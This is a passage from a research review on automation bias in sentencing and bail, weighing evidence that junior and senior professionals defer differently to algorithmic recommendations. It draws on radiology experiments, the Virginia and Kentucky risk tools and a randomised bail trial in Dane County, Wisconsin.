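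| Readers (three in each group) | Sure there was no aneurysm, without AI | Sure there was no aneurysm, with the AI's false alarm | Follow-up MRI scans recommended, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with 6–12 months in neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 and 21 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 and 9 |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 and 6 |

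Without the AI, the three groups were about equally sure that these spots were harmless. The false alarms removed that certainty in a net 12 of the residents' 30 readings, four of the qualified radiologists' and none of the neuroradiologists'. This pattern would support Ismail's warning, but each group had only three people, so one unusually trusting resident could account for much of the change.

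The same AI also helped the residents most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the two qualified groups found nearly all of them unaided. Two other studies also found larger benefits for juniors. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a comparison from Singapore, AI raised junior residents' accuracy from 75.8% to 78.9%, but the consultants' improvement from 82.3% to 83.9% was not statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers gained most, but in its own results emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. So experienced doctors sometimes use advice, at least when a case is hard.

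Not every comparison shows juniors benefiting more. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones feedback from an AI that was right about only 12 of 21 sets of X-rays. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, and it didn't help students with X-rays that showed an abnormality. Rainey and colleagues recruited volunteers through a conference and social media in 2021 and showed each one only three sets, so this is weaker evidence than the Munich study.

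Residents can also follow wrong advice after reaching the right view themselves. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents saw misleading AI estimates while reading breast scans. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the AI's wrong estimate. They paired a wrong classification with the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. A magistrate could similarly recognise that an offence is minor but impose the recommended 10 months anyway. The study had no senior group, so we can't tell whether experienced radiologists would have done the same.

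Some evidence suggests that professionals look less carefully when they have AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly indicated that a scan was clear, the radiologists looked at it less, and the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%. These missed cancers are omission errors, which in court would mean overlooking mitigating factors that the tool doesn't cover.

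### Experts who ignore good advice

Outside radiology, experienced people often seem to rely too little on algorithms. Logg et al. (2019) asked 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public to estimate a man's weight from a photograph and make three forecasts, two of them about international politics. Participants answered, saw the same advice attributed to either an algorithm or other people, and answered again.

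The public gave more weight to the algorithm than to other people. The professionals heavily discounted both, giving advice less weight than the roughly 0.3 typical in such research. This made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the public did better when it came from the algorithm.

Logg et al. acknowledge that the groups probably differed in more than expertise. For example, all but three of the professionals were men, and the professionals were seven years older than the other group on average. Two of the four questions, on the man's weight and on Tesla's car deliveries, had nothing to do with national security. The main result combines all four questions, so the professionals may have discounted advice because they were confident people rather than because they knew the subject.

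Jacobson, Dobbs‐Marsh and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Civil Jury Verdicts*, found a similar difference among lawyers. They asked pairs of law students and pairs of experienced trial attorneys to estimate what real juries had decided, then showed each person their partner's estimate. Both groups became more accurate after seeing it, but both gave it too little weight, and the attorneys gave it less than the students did. The attorneys' partners were also experienced, so the advice they discounted was presumably well informed.

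This study directly compares legal novices with experienced professionals, and it suggests that novices move further towards advice. Even the students would have done better by moving further, so it doesn't suggest that novices move too far. The advice also came from a peer rather than from software or a superior. Students may feel less free to ignore a tool that the Chief Justice has promoted than to ignore a classmate.

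If sentencing follows this pattern, a tool could create a new disparity between junior and senior judges. Suppose a junior judge and a senior judge would each give an offender six months, and the tool recommends 10 months. If the junior judge gives the recommendation a weight of 0.8 and the senior judge gives it 0.2, their sentences become 9.2 months and 6.8 months. The tool has created a 2.4-month gap between them, although officials introduced it to make sentences more consistent.

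The type of task may also matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that found automation bias with studies that didn't. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that found it used online workers with no stake in the task. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to check, which is a good reason not to apply results from online workers to magistrates. But Dratsch and colleagues found automation bias in radiologists reading mammograms, so doing familiar professional work doesn't reliably prevent it.

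### Experience, rank and familiarity with software

A "junior" magistrate may have sentenced few people, may hold a low rank and fear being reversed on appeal, and may be used to software that older colleagues distrust. These traits usually go together, but not always. A lawyer appointed after 15 years of criminal practice knows the usual sentences but still holds the court's lowest rank. A senior judge who has spent a career on contracts may have little idea what sentence courts usually give for 0.07 grams of methamphetamine.

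Dratsch et al. and Kim et al. sorted radiologists by experience, but their least experienced readers also had the lowest rank, so neither study fully separates the effects of experience and rank. Comments from the Munich radiologists suggest that fear of blame matters too. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Another said that radiologists have to justify disagreeing with the AI to the referring doctors. But fear of blame can't fully explain the residents' behaviour, because the false alarms changed both their ratings of whether an aneurysm was present and the follow-up they recommended.

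To test the effect of rank separately from experience, researchers could tell half of a group of equally experienced magistrates that a senior judge would review every departure from the AI's recommendation. If those magistrates followed bad recommendations more often than the others, the cause would be supervision rather than ignorance of the usual sentence.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined how familiarity with AI affects whether people follow its advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their mind. Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on what they knew about AI, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it. People with the lowest scores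 changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest.

Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. A magistrate who uses a chatbot every day but has never studied its failures might therefore follow a sentencing tool more readily than a colleague who avoids computers. The downward part of the curve is less certain than the rest because few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The figures count changes after both right and wrong advice, so they measure willingness to follow an AI rather than over-reliance.

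Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Both groups had an average age of about 22. When the AI gave wrong advice that participants could have checked, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the others. So age alone doesn't determine how often young people follow bad advice.

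The cadets had received training in decision-making and AI, which may explain why they followed wrong advice less often than the other young people did, but Kahn and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The difference could also reflect West Point's selection of students or the three years between the surveys, which took place in 2022 and 2025. The cadets' greater familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be the reason, because familiarity didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice. However, that analysis looked for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the earlier one. The cadets rejected good advice about as often as the other young people did.

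### Learning to sentence with a tool

Magistrates who defer to an AI sentencing tool in their first year might defer less as experience improves their own estimates. But if they rely on the tool from the start, they may never get the practice they need to improve, and after 10 years on the bench their estimates may be no better than a beginner's.

Relying on an AI tool may hinder learning more in sentencing than in fields such as radiology. A radiologist can eventually learn from a biopsy or a later scan that they were wrong, but a magistrate gets no such correction and learns the usual sentence largely by reading what other courts did and why. The tool saves magistrates much of that reading, but a recommendation of nine months doesn't teach them, as the reading would, which facts led earlier judges to give longer or shorter sentences.

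The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals* lists the possibility, in its discussion of legal research software, that overreliance will undermine the training of junior court staff and junior lawyers. It gives no data on how often this happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states more generally that automation bias undermines competence by discouraging people from reasoning and checking for themselves.

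Evidence from medicine is suggestive but mostly covers short-term effects. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports experimental evidence that structured help from a language model can improve trainees' immediate diagnoses, but that its convenience may lead them to trust it too much and consider fewer diagnoses themselves. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small set of trial interviews, most participants did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, although loss of skill emerged as a possible risk. Doctors who trained before these tools existed may not be the best judges of that risk, because they already have the skills a new trainee might fail to develop.

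The studies in which AI helped juniors most are also inconclusive. The Munich residents found every aneurysm while the AI was marking them, but nobody tested whether they had become better or worse at finding aneurysms alone. A tool could teach skills as well as replace them. A magistrate who writes down a sentence before seeing the recommendation, then reads the cases behind it, can learn a little at each hearing about what other courts do, but would learn much less by opening the tool first and adopting its number.

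Researchers could measure the difference in Malaysia, because magistrates in Sabah and Sarawak use the tool and those in the Peninsula apparently don't. They could give magistrates from both regions the same case files, without recommendations, and see whether those who began their careers with the tool give more erratic sentences or miss more mitigating facts than peninsular colleagues with the same length of service. They would need to account for regional differences in the usual sentence.

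The effects might take a long time to appear, because today's senior judges learned to sentence without the software and can recognise a strange recommendation when a case reaches them on appeal. In 20 years, the judges hearing appeals may have used the tool since they first became magistrates.

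## Before-and-after studies of American courts

Virginia's courts have used a risk assessment instrument in sentencing statewide since 2002, long enough for researchers to see what judges do with such a tool once they are used to it. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976 and changed how judges use the scores in 2011. Unlike the experiments, studies of these courts observe judges deciding real cases. But nobody planted errors in the scores, and researchers have to estimate what each judge would have done without the scores.

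### Estimating what judges would have done

The simplest method is to compare sentences before and after a court adopts a tool. This can mislead if something else changes at the same time. A legislature may pass several reforms at once, police may arrest different people, or prosecutors may change the charges they bring because they know which offences the tool covers.

Researchers reduce this problem by also tracking cases that the tool doesn't cover:

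effect = (covered cases after − covered cases before) − (other cases after − other cases before).

Suppose a court starts scoring drug offenders but not burglars, and the share sent to custody then falls from 80% to 74% among drug offenders and from 80% to 76% among burglars. Something other than the tool presumably caused a four-point fall in both groups, so the tool's estimated effect is the remaining two-point fall among drug offenders. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the tool.

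A second method compares defendants whose scores fall just above and just below a threshold. Suppose defendants with nine points get a recommendation of leniency and those with 10 do not. The two groups should be much alike, so a marked difference in their sentences probably comes from the recommendation. This method fails if whoever fills in the form lowers the scores of favoured defendants to get them below the threshold. It also describes only borderline cases. Random assignment, as in an experiment in Wisconsin, avoids most of these problems, but courts rarely allow it.

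### How Virginia's score becomes a recommendation

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) uses both methods to study the Virginia tool. Of the American tools in these studies, the Virginia tool is the most similar to the Sabah tool because it makes a recommendation about the sentence, although it proposes a milder kind of punishment rather than a number of months.

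Virginia abolished parole in 1994, which, according to *Assessing Risk*, led to fears of a fiscal "collapse" of the prison system. To free up beds, the state set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences if they have no violent convictions and the state's sentencing guidelines recommend custody.

According to an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), a probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet after conviction that assigns points for factors such as age, sex, unemployment and previous convictions. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the nine added for having been locked up five or more times as an adult. The total is meant to predict whether the person will be convicted of another felony within three years. Virginia's sentencing commission set the original cutoff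 to identify the lowest-risk 25% of defendants.

If the total is below the cutoff, the officer ticks a box on the cover sheet labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative is probation or a shorter term in jail for someone facing prison, and no custody for someone facing jail. The tick stands out more than the score, which the judge has to turn the pages to find.

Virginia's judges can easily ignore the tick. They must give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but the tick only adds a milder option to the sentences that count as within them, so a judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison for the usual term doesn't have to explain why. The Virginia results therefore show how judges treat advice they can reject without explanation. A magistrate who expects questions about departing from a recommendation may behave differently.

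### What Virginia's judges did

Judges followed the recommendation in 44% of the cases that had one. Some of those defendants would have avoided custody anyway, so comparing defendants just either side of the score cutoff gives a better idea of the recommendation's effect. Defendants who just missed a recommendation were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those who just got one, so the recommendation kept about one borderline defendant in 17 out of custody. In the appendix to their published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) estimate that defendants who just missed a recommendation also got sentences 1.75 months longer, when the average was 10.7 months. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that officials had manipulated scores around the cutoff.

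Some of the deference and some of the departures in these figures reflect the choices of prosecutors and defence lawyers as well as the judge's. Around 88% of felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the lawyers had already agreed, and the score was available while they negotiated.

The tool didn't reduce custody among eligible defendants overall. The estimated change was a rise of one percentage point, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. Sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. The longer sentences are odd because the tool made no recommendation about high scorers. The judges, or the lawyers who negotiated the plea deals, seem to have read the lack of a recommendation as advice to be harsh.

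Reoffending didn't fall, as it should have if judges had locked up riskier people and released safer ones. The share of defendants convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The share convicted within three years of release rose by 1.6 points, which is probably not chance.

The score also predicted reoffending poorly. If we pick at random one defendant who reoffended and one who didn't, the first has the higher score 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac built a more elaborate model from the same records and reached only 59%. A judge who gave the score little weight therefore lost little information. This makes Virginia weaker evidence against Ismail, since judges who disregard a poor predictor might still defer to a tool that shows what sentences other courts usually impose.

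Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) seems to contradict the finding of no overall change. It describes a study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions in which low-risk offenders got markedly less jail time. But both can be true, because Stevenson and Doleac also found shorter sentences for low scorers, and the total stayed the same only because high scorers got longer ones. (The software that Tulane calls AI is, in this case, a points checklist.)

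### Whom the judges favoured

Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations in a pattern. The appendix compares defendants who had the same score, the same guideline sentence and the same judge, and estimates how their sentences still differed:

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 7% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
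| Black | 12% longer |

The leniency towards young people has a legitimate legal explanation. Courts have long given young people milder sentences because they are less culpable, while a risk instrument rates them as higher risk because they reoffend more. Judges who noticed this conflict mostly kept to their own view. After the tool was introduced, the likelihood of custody for defendants under 23 rose by four percentage points relative to older defendants. In simulations where every judge followed the tool, the relative increase was eight to 16 points, depending on how "following" was defined.

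So the judges became harsher towards young defendants, but not as harsh as the tool's scores implied. This is strong evidence against the idea that judges simply follow a score. Ismail feared that young magistrates would not make this sort of correction, because it requires knowing why age matters in sentencing as well as that it predicts crime.

Departures were not always corrections, though. There is no comparable legal reason to give Black defendants longer sentences than white defendants with the same score, although details missing from the records could explain part of the difference. Judges also didn't seem to depart because they were better at spotting who would reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac's own risk model didn't predict which recommendations judges would reject. An override shows that the judge or the lawyers wanted something other than what the tool proposed, but not that they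 had thought harder about the case.

A judge who overrides the tool for a sympathetic 20-year-old may still accept its recommendation for another defendant without scrutiny. The 44% average doesn't rule out this kind of selective deference.

### Differences between judges and over time

*Judging Risk* found that judges' use of the tool was "highly variable". In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered its results, while 38% relied primarily on judicial experience. One judge compared using the tool to going to psychics.

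Stevenson and Doleac measured how much each judge's decisions jumped at the cutoff, then analysed the half of judges with the bigger jumps separately. Most results for this group, including the leniency towards young defendants, were similar to those for the whole state, but the results on race differed. Across the state, they found no evidence that the tool had changed racial disparities, but among these more responsive judges, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac call the relative increase a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, because judges who respond more to the tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Their measure of responsiveness is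 also noisy, though they don't think the noise makes a false alarm about race more likely.

They also checked whether responsive judges were more or less experienced than the others, which would help test Ismail's warning, but found nothing robust enough to report. Their measure was noisy and could have missed a moderate link, so this is weak evidence that experience made little difference. The Virginia judges are also very different from Malaysian magistrates at the start of their careers, since the state legislature appoints the judges for eight-year terms and they handle felonies.

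The jump at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, had shrunk a year later, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted from custody fell gradually from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

We would expect the opposite if judges deferred more as they got used to the tool. Some of the judges sitting in 2017 must have joined the bench after 2002 and never sentenced without it, yet they don't seem to have relied on it more than their predecessors did. Training sessions and reminders may have boosted the early figures, or judges may have tried the tool and found it unhelpful. Either way, a study of the first two years would have exaggerated the tool's lasting influence. The Khazanah figure may also overstate lasting influence, because it dates from the Sabah tool's first year.

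### Kentucky's bail reform

Kentucky's tool is used for bail, so it is less directly relevant to sentencing than Virginia's. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson found "virtually no evidence" in earlier research on how such tools affected outcomes. Her study of Kentucky was among the first to provide some.

From June 2011, Kentucky's judges had to consider a risk score before setting bail. Scores of 0 to 5 were classed as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high (Minneapolis Fed, *Who Decides*). The policy recommended that judges not demand money from anyone with low or moderate risk. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior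 ways," she said.

The reform also seems to have widened racial disparities in pretrial release, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports. Stevenson and Doleac, citing Stevenson's work and a 2019 paper by Alex Albright, say this was largely because some regions took up the tool more than others. If judges in mostly white counties follow lenient recommendations more often than judges in mixed ones, white defendants gain more across the state, even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. A sentencing tool could create similar gaps between districts if magistrates deferred to it in some courts but not in others.

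### Following a recommendation for cover

Albright's study of the Kentucky reform relied on the fact that judges could already see the risk level before June 2011, and that officials calculated it the same way afterwards. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, the policy mainly added advice not to require money bail. If judges had cared only about the predicted risk, this advice should not have changed their decisions.

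Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for these defendants, compared with high-risk defendants, for whom judges received no new advice. That figure overstates the effect of the advice, because the policy also required judges to look at the risk level, and some had not been doing so. To correct for this, Albright examined decisions around the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The jump in decisions there suggested that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% gave the 30–40% estimate for borderline cases mentioned earlier.

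As a further check, Albright looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see without an algorithm that these people were low risk, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points after the recommendation was introduced.

This fits Albright's explanation that judges followed the advice to protect themselves from blame, whether or not they trusted the predictions. But the evidence doesn't rule out other motives. The recommendation also showed judges what the state wanted, and some may have complied out of respect for the policy. Fear of blame also doesn't easily explain why the effect Stevenson measured faded, since a recommendation should have offered much the same protection in 2016 as in 2011.

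Virginia's separate instrument for sex offenders also supports the idea. It can only raise the top of the guideline range, by 50%, 100% or 300%. After Virginia introduced it in 2001, people convicted of rape became five percentage points less likely to go to custody, and their sentences fell by about 24%. But Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, report that sentences for sexual assault rose, as the state had intended. Their 2019 paper suggests that judges felt safer being lenient to a rapist when they could point to a low score, and several judges told them so.

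Judges in both states seem to have used the tools as cover for leniency, whereas Ismail worried about harshness. A magistrate who privately favours six months gets no cover from a recommendation of 10 months, and may feel more exposed than without the tool. The mechanism is the same, but its effect on defendants depends on what the tool recommends.

### Results across many studies

Virginia and Kentucky may not be typical. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies, Viljoen and colleagues found that adopting risk instruments was associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). If a court sends 80% of defendants to custody, the odds of custody are 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.63 gives about 2.5 to 1, or a custody rate of about 72%.

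A fall of eight points would be substantial, and Virginia's results for nonviolent offenders rule out a fall that large there. But Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of their evidence as low. Even a reliable average would be weak evidence of deference, because a court that adopts a tool to reduce its jail population may also release more people for other reasons.

### Recommendations in months

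The instruments in these studies mostly left the length of the sentence to the judge, but Virginia's judges also saw the range proposed by the state's guidelines, on the same sheet, just above the box for alternative punishment. That range is much closer to what a Sabah magistrate sees. About 80% of sentences complied with the guidelines, while judges followed 44% of the diversion recommendations.

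That contrast doesn't prove that judges defer more to recommended sentence lengths than to recommendations based on risk. A range is easier to match than a single instruction, lawyers bargain with the guidelines in mind, and judges must justify sentences outside them. Since 2009, the legislature has also formally considered judges' compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them.

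Better evidence comes from a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, described by Albright, of cases in which somebody had miscalculated the guideline sentence. Much like the errors researchers plant in experiments, these mistakes changed the recommendation without changing the offence. Recommendations that were too high or too low affected the sentences judges imposed. This is over-reliance in real courts, at least where the judge could have caught the mistake by checking the calculation. The study concerns sentencing guidelines rather than AI, and judges in general rather than juniors, but it is closer to the situation Ismail described than any of the findings about risk scores.

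## A randomised trial in Wisconsin and studies of how often officials override

Researchers studying Virginia and Kentucky had to estimate what judges would have done without a tool, but in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers could measure it. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county's court showed the judicial officer a risk assessment in roughly half of its bail hearings, chosen effectively at random, and withheld it in the rest. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the experiment as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

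A commissioner presides over these hearings. Magistrates do the same job in other American courts, so commissioners are closer in rank to Ismail's young magistrates than the Virginia judges were.

### How the trial worked

The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age, current charge and criminal record. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags people with an elevated risk of violence. A second step combines these scores with local policy to recommend either a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return to court, or cash bail, which the person must pay before going home. The commissioner can adopt this recommendation unchanged, as a Sabah magistrate can adopt a recommended term, but the bail recommendation concerns how the person will behave before trial rather than what punishment they deserve.

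A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. Staff printed the assessment for the court in even-numbered cases, and the software blocked them from printing it in odd-numbered ones. Staff calculated the assessment in every case, so the researchers knew what the tool would have recommended even when the commissioner didn't see it. No comparable data exist for Malaysia.

For *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) observed some of the hearings. Each typically lasted three to seven minutes, and the commissioner saw 20 to 40 people in an afternoon. If time pressure makes people stop checking, it should have done so here.

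### What the recommendation changed

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. Their counts show how often the decision matched the recommendation:

| The tool recommended | Matched when the commissioner did not see it | Matched when the commissioner saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) |
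| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Either | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

The commissioner's decisions matched the tool's recommendation 75.5% of the time when the commissioner saw it and 69.9% of the time when nobody in the courtroom did, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Seeing the recommendation increased agreement by a net 5.6 percentage points, equivalent to a little under one in five of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it. The standard error is two points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

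Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 70% of the cases in which they didn't see it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review mistakenly gives this as the rate at which judges who saw the tool followed it, but the error makes little difference to their argument.

The commissioner granted 705 signature bonds in each group, because the tool moved about as many people towards cash bail as away from it. Comparing bail totals would therefore have shown no effect, which is why Imai and colleagues could report "little overall impact" on decisions from nearly the same data.

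The recommendation seems to have had more influence when it was harsh, raising agreement by about eight points, and by about three when it was lenient. Ismail feared influence in that direction, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Imai and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

In their interim report, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied less when the commissioner had the tool, a change they call strong. This is encouraging for Malaysian officials, who promised the same kind of consistency, because it shows that a tool can make decisions somewhat more consistent without its user simply deferring to it.

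*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results for the whole 30 months. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the tool was available, compared with 58% when it was not. Most of the difference came from people being given bail of $500 or less instead. The summary calls such changes modest, but the people affected had to find the money or stay in jail.

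### Mistakes with and without the tool

If a commissioner releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible. An unnecessary demand for cash is much harder to identify, because nobody can observe how the defendant would have behaved with a signature bond.

Random assignment offers a way round this. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the commissioner releases more such people when he has the tool, he must be making fewer unnecessary demands for cash. So, with each term measured as a share of all cases in the group,

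change in errors = change in people released who reoffended − change in people released who did not.

Imai and colleagues' table shows that, without the tool, the commissioner gave signature bonds to 211 people who went on to commit a new crime and 494 who didn't, out of 943. With it, the figures were 202 and 503 out of 948. Errors therefore fell by a little under two percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points on these raw counts. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjust for differences between the defendants, found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

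The tool did no noticeable good or harm. In the full results, 28% of people committed a new crime when the commissioner had the tool and 27% when he didn't. Danser and colleagues suspect that the scores distinguished poorly between higher and lower risks, and that bail had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave after a signature bond but not after having to pay bail.

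The trial had no group in which the commissioner followed the tool's recommendation every time, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results that the data allowed for one. That range was enough to show that always following the tool would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioner's own decisions did. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and he imposed it in about 25%. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than he did.

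The commissioner in Dane County didn't follow all of the tool's recommendations, and doing so would have been a mistake. But seeing the recommendations didn't make him noticeably better at choosing which ones to reject.

### One commissioner

Greiner and colleagues report that one man, Jason Hanson, conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings in the trial, though papers about it often refer to "judges". He had met the researchers while they were planning the trial, so he was probably not new to the job when it started. We can't learn from the trial how a newcomer would have responded.

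The trial's 1,891 cases all involved the same commissioner, so they give a fairly precise estimate of how that commissioner responded to one tool, but almost no information about how commissioners differ.

Hanson told the researchers, "It's the best tool I have", and believed it improved his decisions. He said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on crime, missed hearings or time in jail. Yet his decisions shifted only slightly, which suggests that a person can like a tool a great deal and still mostly decide as before.

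The trial may also understate the tool's influence on Hanson. He said that as he grew familiar with the tool, he got better at guessing the scores he couldn't see. He could also remember people who had appeared before him in the past. If he used those guesses, the tool influenced decisions in both groups, and comparing the groups would miss that influence. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* uses the Dane County data to simulate how the design of such an experiment can change the effect it measures, although the simulation relies on a model of how judges respond.

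Hanson also said that he focused on the scores and the facts behind them. He said he paid less attention to the final recommendation because he doubted that it was based on evidence and suspected that it came out of a debate about community standards. The 5.6-point shift therefore measures movement towards the part of the printout he trusted least. He could be selective because he understood roughly how the recommendation was made and could see the scores separately. A Sabah magistrate who sees nine months and a percentage has less information to choose from.

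The lawyers may have passed on some of the tool's influence. Prosecutors and public defenders usually received the printout only minutes before the hearing, and Hanson often asked them to frame their arguments around it or explain why they wanted something different. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, he ordinarily granted one. So a prosecutor who read a low score and stopped asking for cash could have changed the outcome even if Hanson gave the score no weight himself. Asking lawyers to explain departures is mixed evidence for the second half of Ismail's warning. It invites them to challenge the tool, but it also makes the tool's recommendation the starting point, and they had only minutes to prepare a reply.

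Circuit judges, who rank above commissioners and review their bail decisions, mostly didn't look at the printout even when they could. One told the Associated Press (2019) that some people think a risk assessment is "like a Magic 8 Ball that works". This is weak evidence that senior judges are more sceptical of tools than junior ones, because reviewing a decision is a different task from making one, and the circuit judges were not randomly assigned to see the printout.

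*Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, where the researchers recorded all the information judges had when they made their decisions. This makes it easier to work out whether a judge who rejected a recommendation had information the tool lacked. But to test Ismail's claim, a trial would also have to compare judges with different amounts of experience.

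### Good and bad overrides

The best evidence on differences between judges comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail judges in another American city who could override an algorithm's recommendation. The court assigned cases to judges at random, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants and could be compared.

In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the sample included 62 judges, so only about six did better.

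Their review also found that the successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. When the researchers gave a model extra information from the case reports, it became better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'. This suggests that the successful judges were using relevant facts that the algorithm didn't have, but there were only six of these judges, so the evidence is tentative.

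A high override rate therefore doesn't prove good judgment. Most of these judges gave an algorithm less weight than its accuracy warranted, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. This is the opposite of the problem Ismail described. If a court responded to his warning by simply encouraging magistrates to depart from recommendations more often, their sentences might become worse as well as more independent.

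The Dane County results suggest the opposite, since Hanson did better than his tool would have done alone. The studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tools in different places and measured performance differently. But they show that we need to know how good a tool is before we can say whether a judge defers to it too much.

The successful judges differed from the others in which facts they used. A young magistrate who notices that a defendant carried drugs under threat has the same sort of private information, and a good reason to override the recommendation. Angelova and colleagues' result makes it important to find out whether novices notice such facts less often than experienced judges, which is still unknown.

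### When the scores were wrong

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, examines a fault in a child-welfare tool that produced by accident the kind of errors researchers plant in experiments. The three worked with the human services department of Allegheny County, where staff decided which reports about children needed a closer look. The software miscalculated some inputs about families' previous involvement with child welfare, so staff sometimes saw a wrong score.

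According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the staff could look up the correct history in the county's own data systems and use it to make better-informed decisions. This is encouraging evidence, from work with real families, that people can catch a computer's mistakes. It also fits Skitka's conclusion that people mostly go wrong by failing to check.

How well the result applies to magistrates depends on the type of fault. If the Sabah tool used the wrong drug weight, the magistrate would have a fair chance of noticing, because they entered the weight themselves and heard it in court. If the tool had learned from miscoded past sentences, or gave age too much importance, the facts of the case would look right and only the recommended term would be wrong. To notice that, a magistrate would need to look up comparable cases or already know the usual sentence,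 which a beginner may not.

### When officials nearly always agree

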